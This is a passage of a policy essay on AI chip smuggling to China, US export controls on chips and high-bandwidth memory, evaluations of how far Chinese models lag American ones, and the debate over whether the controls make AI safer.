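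The same 660,000 H100-equivalents are only about 3% of the world's stock, which must therefore be around 22 million. China has about 1.86 million of those, or 8.5%, so the smuggled chips make up about a third of its stock. According to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket". That is defensible as a description of smuggled chips' share of the world's compute, but not of their share of China's.

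These estimates exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald wrote in November 2026 that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. His figure is consistent with Epoch AI's median of about a third because it also counts the rented chips.

### What would narrow the range

On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of something he had long denied. He also said that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025, after learning that Megaspeed didn't want Nvidia to look into some of the chips. The admission makes it hard to argue that the number of smuggled chips is close to zero,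 but it doesn't help much in choosing between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

Nvidia could do more than any outside researcher to establish how many chips are smuggled. Huang told the senators that diversion happens further down the supply chain and that knowing the end users is "a real problem" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He also said that not every customer or country would accept Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's tool for locating chips. Smugglers would presumably refuse it, so data from willing customers would be of little help in counting smuggled chips.

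In a comment on the EA Forum post *The economics of compute export controls*, Grunewald wrote that he was "kind of skeptical" that the data exist for the study it proposed. The post suggested studying the controls with input-output analysis, which uses tables of what each industry buys from the others to trace how a shock in one spreads. Grunewald wrote that very little is known about smuggling volumes, about which Chinese companies rent which chips from which cloud providers, or about how readily buyers switch to substitutes, though he asked to be told if he was wrong. He co-authored the estimate that the others build on, so his doubts are a good reason to treat the medians as rough.

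Trade statistics are one source that doesn't depend on journalists finding vendors. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. One would expect this gap from smuggling, because selling the chips is legal in China and importers there have less to hide. At the prices in the Super Micro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. But some of the gap may be innocent. Customs agencies often record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going next, so servers that travel legally through a third country can leave a similar gap.

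Serial numbers would be even more useful, because Epoch AI could use them to measure the detection rate instead of guessing it. If investigators recorded the serial numbers of 200 smuggled servers in China, chosen more or less at random, and found that 50 came from cases already on Epoch AI's list, the detection rate would be about 25%. At present, Epoch AI can't tell how many of the servers that reporters saw for sale in China came from the Super Micro scheme.

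Random inspections would avoid the need for a detection rate. Grunewald and Aird calculated that if companies had exported a million controlled chips, BIS could check 500 and be 90% confident of noticing that 10,000 were missing. This was too cautious, since 500 checks would give more than 99% confidence and about 230 would be enough for 90%. Estimating how many are missing takes a larger sample, but still a manageable one. If 3% of chips were missing, a sample of 1,000 would put the share between about 2% and 4%, a far narrower range than Epoch AI's. Inspections would also require a chip registry and access to the data centres.

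## Whether the export controls are worth having

Grunewald thinks the export controls are worth having even though smugglers keep evading them. His case depends on three claims: the controls hold back Chinese AI, China can't soon make enough good chips of its own, and AI will be safer if the US is ahead. The evidence is strongest for the claim about Chinese chips and weakest for the one about safety.

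### How far behind Chinese models are

The *Substrate* post on how banned chips reach China cites a US government evaluation that put Chinese models about eight months behind. It also cites reports about the chips DeepSeek uses for training. DeepSeek is a Chinese developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

The evaluation comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a government testing centre, which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 with a method borrowed from school exams. The method gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times higher. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should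 solve it about 93% of the time. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 is only about two months behind. The choice of tests explains much of the difference between that estimate and CAISI's. V4 scored 97% to GPT-5.5's 100% on one public maths benchmark, but 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a software test that CAISI keeps private. CAISI's estimate is probably the better one, because developers can prepare a model for public tests and because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results.

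Later evaluations mostly found a smaller gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, matched GPT-5.2 from the previous December. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had measured a shrinking gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models.

| Evaluator | What it compared | Lag |
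|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking ability | about 4 months |
| UK AISI | leading open-weight models, hacking ability | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023, overall | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |

In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had overtaken Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in the Arena text ranking. The headline went too far, because K3 still trailed the best American models at cyberattacks. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test, K3 did not take full control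 of the target in any of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about 20.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. But a small difference in scores can go with a long delay. V4 was within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on that maths benchmark but eight months behind overall.

### Whether the controls caused the gap

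Eight months was a fair figure for the gap in the spring, and four to eight fits most of the 2026 measurements. It is much harder to say how much of the gap is due to the controls. Epoch AI's comparison starts after the controls did, so it has no earlier period to compare with. American companies can also raise more money, and would probably outbid Chinese ones for many of the chips in an open market.

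Distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, complicates things further because it can save a developer a lot of work and compute. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this with American models, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic blames unauthorised distillation for the narrowing gap. Anthropic competes with these developers, so it has an interest in the matter. But if Anthropic is right, the gap would be wider without distillation, and its present size understates the effect of the chip controls.

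The best evidence so far is from November 2026, when BIS restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot clearly depends on those chips. It usually leaves six months between major models, but expects that to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

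But this is a forecast, and it assumes a complete cut-off. OpenAI and Anthropic were also tightening their defences against distillation at the time, and The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delay of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, to both the chip controls and these defences. The same uncertainty applies to the prediction, reported in Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

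The evidence on training chips is mixed. In 2025 a chip policy specialist wrote on the EA Forum that DeepSeek had spent the year trying to train a model on Huawei's chips without success. But Brookings says Z.ai built GLM-5 entirely with Chinese chips, which would mean they are good enough to train a strong model. Even so, the restrictions on foreign data centres are reportedly delaying GLM-5.5, which suggests that Z.ai doesn't have enough Chinese chips.

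The same specialist pointed out that if the US has ten times as much compute as China, it can run ten times as many AI agents, even if the models are equally good. None of these evaluations measures that difference. The controls may therefore do more to limit how much AI China can use than how good its best model is. They probably also account for some of the gap in quality, but nobody has shown how many months of it.

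### Chips made in China

*Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) identifies manufacturing as the main obstacle. SMIC, China's leading contract chip maker, reached volume production of "7 nanometre" chips in 2023, five years after TSMC. (The number now names a generation of chips and no longer measures anything on them.) Chinese companies were less far behind in chip design. On one language model test, a server with chips from the Chinese company Biren handled 14,000 queries a second, compared with 12,000 to 19,000 for Nvidia A100 servers. But Biren had relied on a foreign factory to make its chips, and the October 2022 rules cut off its access to that factory.

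The hardest part to replace is lithography, the printing of circuits on silicon. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and China has been unable to buy them since 2019. SMIC instead uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times, which is slower and ruins more chips. In forum comments from 2025, Grunewald expected China to lack EUV machines for at least another five years, and possibly well into the 2030s. He noted that SMEE, a company founded 23 years earlier to build Chinese lithography machines, hadn't yet produced even the older type that SMIC buys from ASML.

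By February 2026 Grunewald was also concerned with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because processors have sped up far more than memory has. HBM is a stack of memory chips connected vertically through the silicon. It sits right beside the processor, so data can move along many more parallel channels than from ordinary memory elsewhere on the board. HBM now makes up half the production cost of an AI chip.

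In their *AI Frontiers* article, Grunewald and Raghav Akula report that South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and America's Micron make 97% of the world's HBM. China's leading memory maker, CXMT, was producing a generation of HBM that Korean companies first made in 2016. It was also developing a newer one, three to four years behind its rivals.

The article's guess is that Chinese companies can make about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for some 600,000 chips comparable to the H100. Assuming eight stacks per chip and a 30% loss in production, as the article does, gives about 610,000 chips (7 million ÷ 8 × 0.7). But this calculation is only right if the 7 million are finished stacks. A die is a single layer of a stack, so if the figure counts dies, China could make several times fewer AI chips than that.

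The US restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024. The article identifies several gaps in those rules:

| Gap | What it allowed | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions for Japanese and Dutch equipment makers | Chinese companies still buy older lithography machines | Press the Dutch to stop servicing ASML machines in China, and perhaps to stop the remaining sales |
| No controls on tools for hybrid bonding, which makes stacks thinner | China can prepare for later generations of HBM | Consider restricting these tools |
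| A month's delay before the rules took effect, after nine months of signals | Huawei and others stockpiled about 13 million Samsung stacks | Give minimal notice |
| CXMT left off the Entity List, the US list of restricted foreign buyers | CXMT buys foreign tools more easily | Add CXMT to the list |
| No limit on HBM already attached to a processor | Taiwanese companies reportedly attached it loosely to simple chips, so that buyers could take it off | Warn manufacturers about such orders and investigate offenders |

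Some of the proposed remedies conflict. One is for the US to act fast, even without full agreement from its allies, but much of the equipment is Dutch or Japanese. Tokyo Electron, for example, gets 45% of its revenue from China, and Japan lobbied hard on its behalf to keep CXMT off the list. The proposed last resort is for BIS to revoke Japan's exemption, but the US could then lose cooperation it needs elsewhere.

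The stockpile is relevant to Grunewald's concession that controls on manufacturing may deserve priority over smuggling. The article says the 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, but this omits the 30% production loss it assumes elsewhere, which would reduce the figure to about 1.1 million. Even that exceeds Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, though an Ascend isn't a full substitute for an H100 and SMIC would still have to make the processors. One late rule may therefore have let more through than years of smuggling. But smuggled chips are ready to use, so they matter more if the next couple of years are decisive.

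Selling China the H200, which the January 2026 rule made possible, partly defeats the purpose of the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because the buyer gets good HBM inside a finished American chip. The administration reasons that Chinese companies with access to H200s won't want Huawei's chips. Grunewald and Akula reply that this strategy also needs strong HBM controls, because those controls limit how many competitive chips Huawei can make.

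### Whether an American lead makes AI safer

In his EA Forum comments, Grunewald argues that a lead would give the US slack to work on safety, though he adds "one can hope". He also thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably be safer if it came from the US, and that American values are better and would show in the AI. He illustrates this by contrasting Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, with xAI's, Grok. But both companies are American, so the contrast is a reason to care which American company is ahead rather than which country.

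There is some evidence that American models have better safeguards against misuse. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models it tested, and that it never refused in ten tasks that involved writing software exploits. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks either. Users who download an open-weight model can also remove its refusals.

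GLM-5.2 did refuse most openly malicious hacking requests, so the Chinese developers aren't ignoring the problem. More importantly, these tests measure what people can get a model to do, and they do little to predict whether a far more capable system, from either country, would stay under human control.

The argument from slack is better, but it depends on what American companies do with their lead. If one of them is eight months ahead of China but only a few weeks ahead of an American rival, it can't slow down for long without falling behind that rival. Export controls don't change this. They do make it easier for the US government to impose a delay on all the companies at once, but that helps only if the government wants to.

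### Trust and a pause

A forum user called alesziegler thinks the controls make the world less safe. If superintelligence may be near, alesziegler argues, the right response is an international pause in AI development. In alesziegler's view, the main obstacle to a pause is competition between the US and China, which the controls worsen by antagonising China's leaders when the two sides need to build trust.

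The argument is also about what each country would have to give up, besides trust. China is unlikely to accept permanently weaker AI than the US has, so a deal would have to set the same limit for both countries. The further ahead the US is, the more it would have to give up, and the less willing Washington would be to accept the deal. alesziegler tentatively suggests that this may be why the US and the Soviet Union agreed to nuclear arms treaties only after the Soviets had roughly caught up.

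Grunewald bases his reply on uncertainty about what governments will do. Someone who isn't the US president can't choose to try negotiation first and fall back on controls later, so they have to consider how easing the controls would turn out across all the possible scenarios. He thinks a negotiated pause is much less likely than a future without one, and that easing the controls unilaterally would barely change the odds. He would accept easing them as part of a deal. He concedes that easing might be the best option if a pause were the only goal, though he can also imagine concessions backfiring.

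Whether easing the controls is worthwhile depends heavily on the odds of a pause. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a pause has a 5% chance of happening and is worth 20 times as much as the controls are worth in a future without one. Easing the controls would then have to raise the chance of a pause from 5% to nearly 10% to be worthwhile. Someone who thinks lack of trust is the main obstacle to a pause might find that plausible, but Grunewald clearly doesn't.

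Neither side offers much evidence. The US eased its rules in January 2026 but tightened others in November, so Chinese leaders have had no sustained concession to respond to. Grunewald's position seems stronger for now, because the US can get something in return for a concession it makes in a negotiation. But this doesn't answer alesziegler's point about the size of the lead. Even if the controls give the US something useful to trade, the lead they help create could make it less willing to bargain.

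alesziegler also has an argument for the case where superintelligence is far off. The US normally keeps such broad trade restrictions for pariah states, and the fear of becoming one discourages countries from military aggression. Treating China partly as a pariah weakens that incentive, because China has less left to lose. This is ingenious but speculative, as alesziegler admits, and it works only if AI chips are more like steel or oil than like the military technologies that countries routinely refuse to sell.

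### Timing

Another EA Forum post argued that chip policy works too slowly to matter. Chip factories take years to build, so if powerful AI comes soon, nothing decided now will change who has the chips. If AI develops slowly, chips will go wherever they earn the most, and the countries that use AI best will benefit no matter who owns the hardware.

Grunewald answered that export controls take effect at different speeds. He estimated that it takes 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips and 6 to 18 months to develop a model on them. On his estimate, chip controls adopted in 2025 would affect Chinese models by 2027. Controls on manufacturing equipment would take until about 2030, and controls on HBM would fall in between.

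He also argued that renting compute is worse than owning it, because developers want control over their data centres, Chinese privacy law makes some computing abroad difficult, and the US could cut off most rented compute. The November 2026 rule on remote access has since partly confirmed the last point.

The revised post concedes that export controls on chips probably matter, but not that policy on where chips are produced does. One disagreement remained. If transformative AI arrives by 2029 or 2030, as some of the forecasters Grunewald mentioned expect, equipment controls that first have an effect in 2030 come too late. The concession about putting manufacturing first is therefore most convincing to people who expect transformative AI to take longer.

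### If superintelligence is distant, or the controls don't work

Brookings argued in February 2026 that tight controls made sense only if superintelligence was close, and that AI progress had reached a plateau. Without that justification, it said, the controls mainly shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese competitors. Another opponent of the controls, alesziegler, instead thinks the case for them is stronger if superintelligence is far away.

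AI progress has not plateaued. In CAISI's results, V4 was about level with GPT-5, so scores rose roughly 460 points in the eight months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which means the odds of solving a task rose fourteenfold. Grunewald also expects AI to matter militarily whatever it does for the economy, which would be a reason for controls even without superintelligence.

The commercial objection is stronger, since every chip Nvidia can't sell is one that Huawei could sell instead. But if Grunewald and Akula are right about memory, Huawei can't make enough chips to fill the market soon. Brookings itself notes that when China approved some imports of the newly available chips, it attached conditions meant to protect its drive for self-reliance. Beijing evidently wants its own chip industry whether or not the US sells it chips.

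Chatham House expects that export controls alone will largely fail to slow China, because smuggling undermines them and developers can get more out of the same chips with better algorithms and model designs. It also thinks spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Its main example of a company that adapted to scarce hardware is DeepSeek, though Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute.

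Efficiency gains help China catch up only to the extent that American companies don't benefit equally. If both sides learn to train a model with half the compute, the side with more chips can still train more or bigger models. It can also spread AI further through its economy, because every user's requests take compute. DeepSeek's price advantage is limited too. CAISI compared DeepSeek's V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found that V4 cost between 53% less and 41% more, depending on the test.

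Chatham House is right that the controls haven't stopped China from building advanced AI. A lag of several months is a modest benefit from a policy that annoys allies and costs American companies sales. Chatham House proposes adding other measures, such as limits on large training runs and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud. Those would work better with the chip controls in place, because a developer with plenty of chips at home doesn't need an American cloud.
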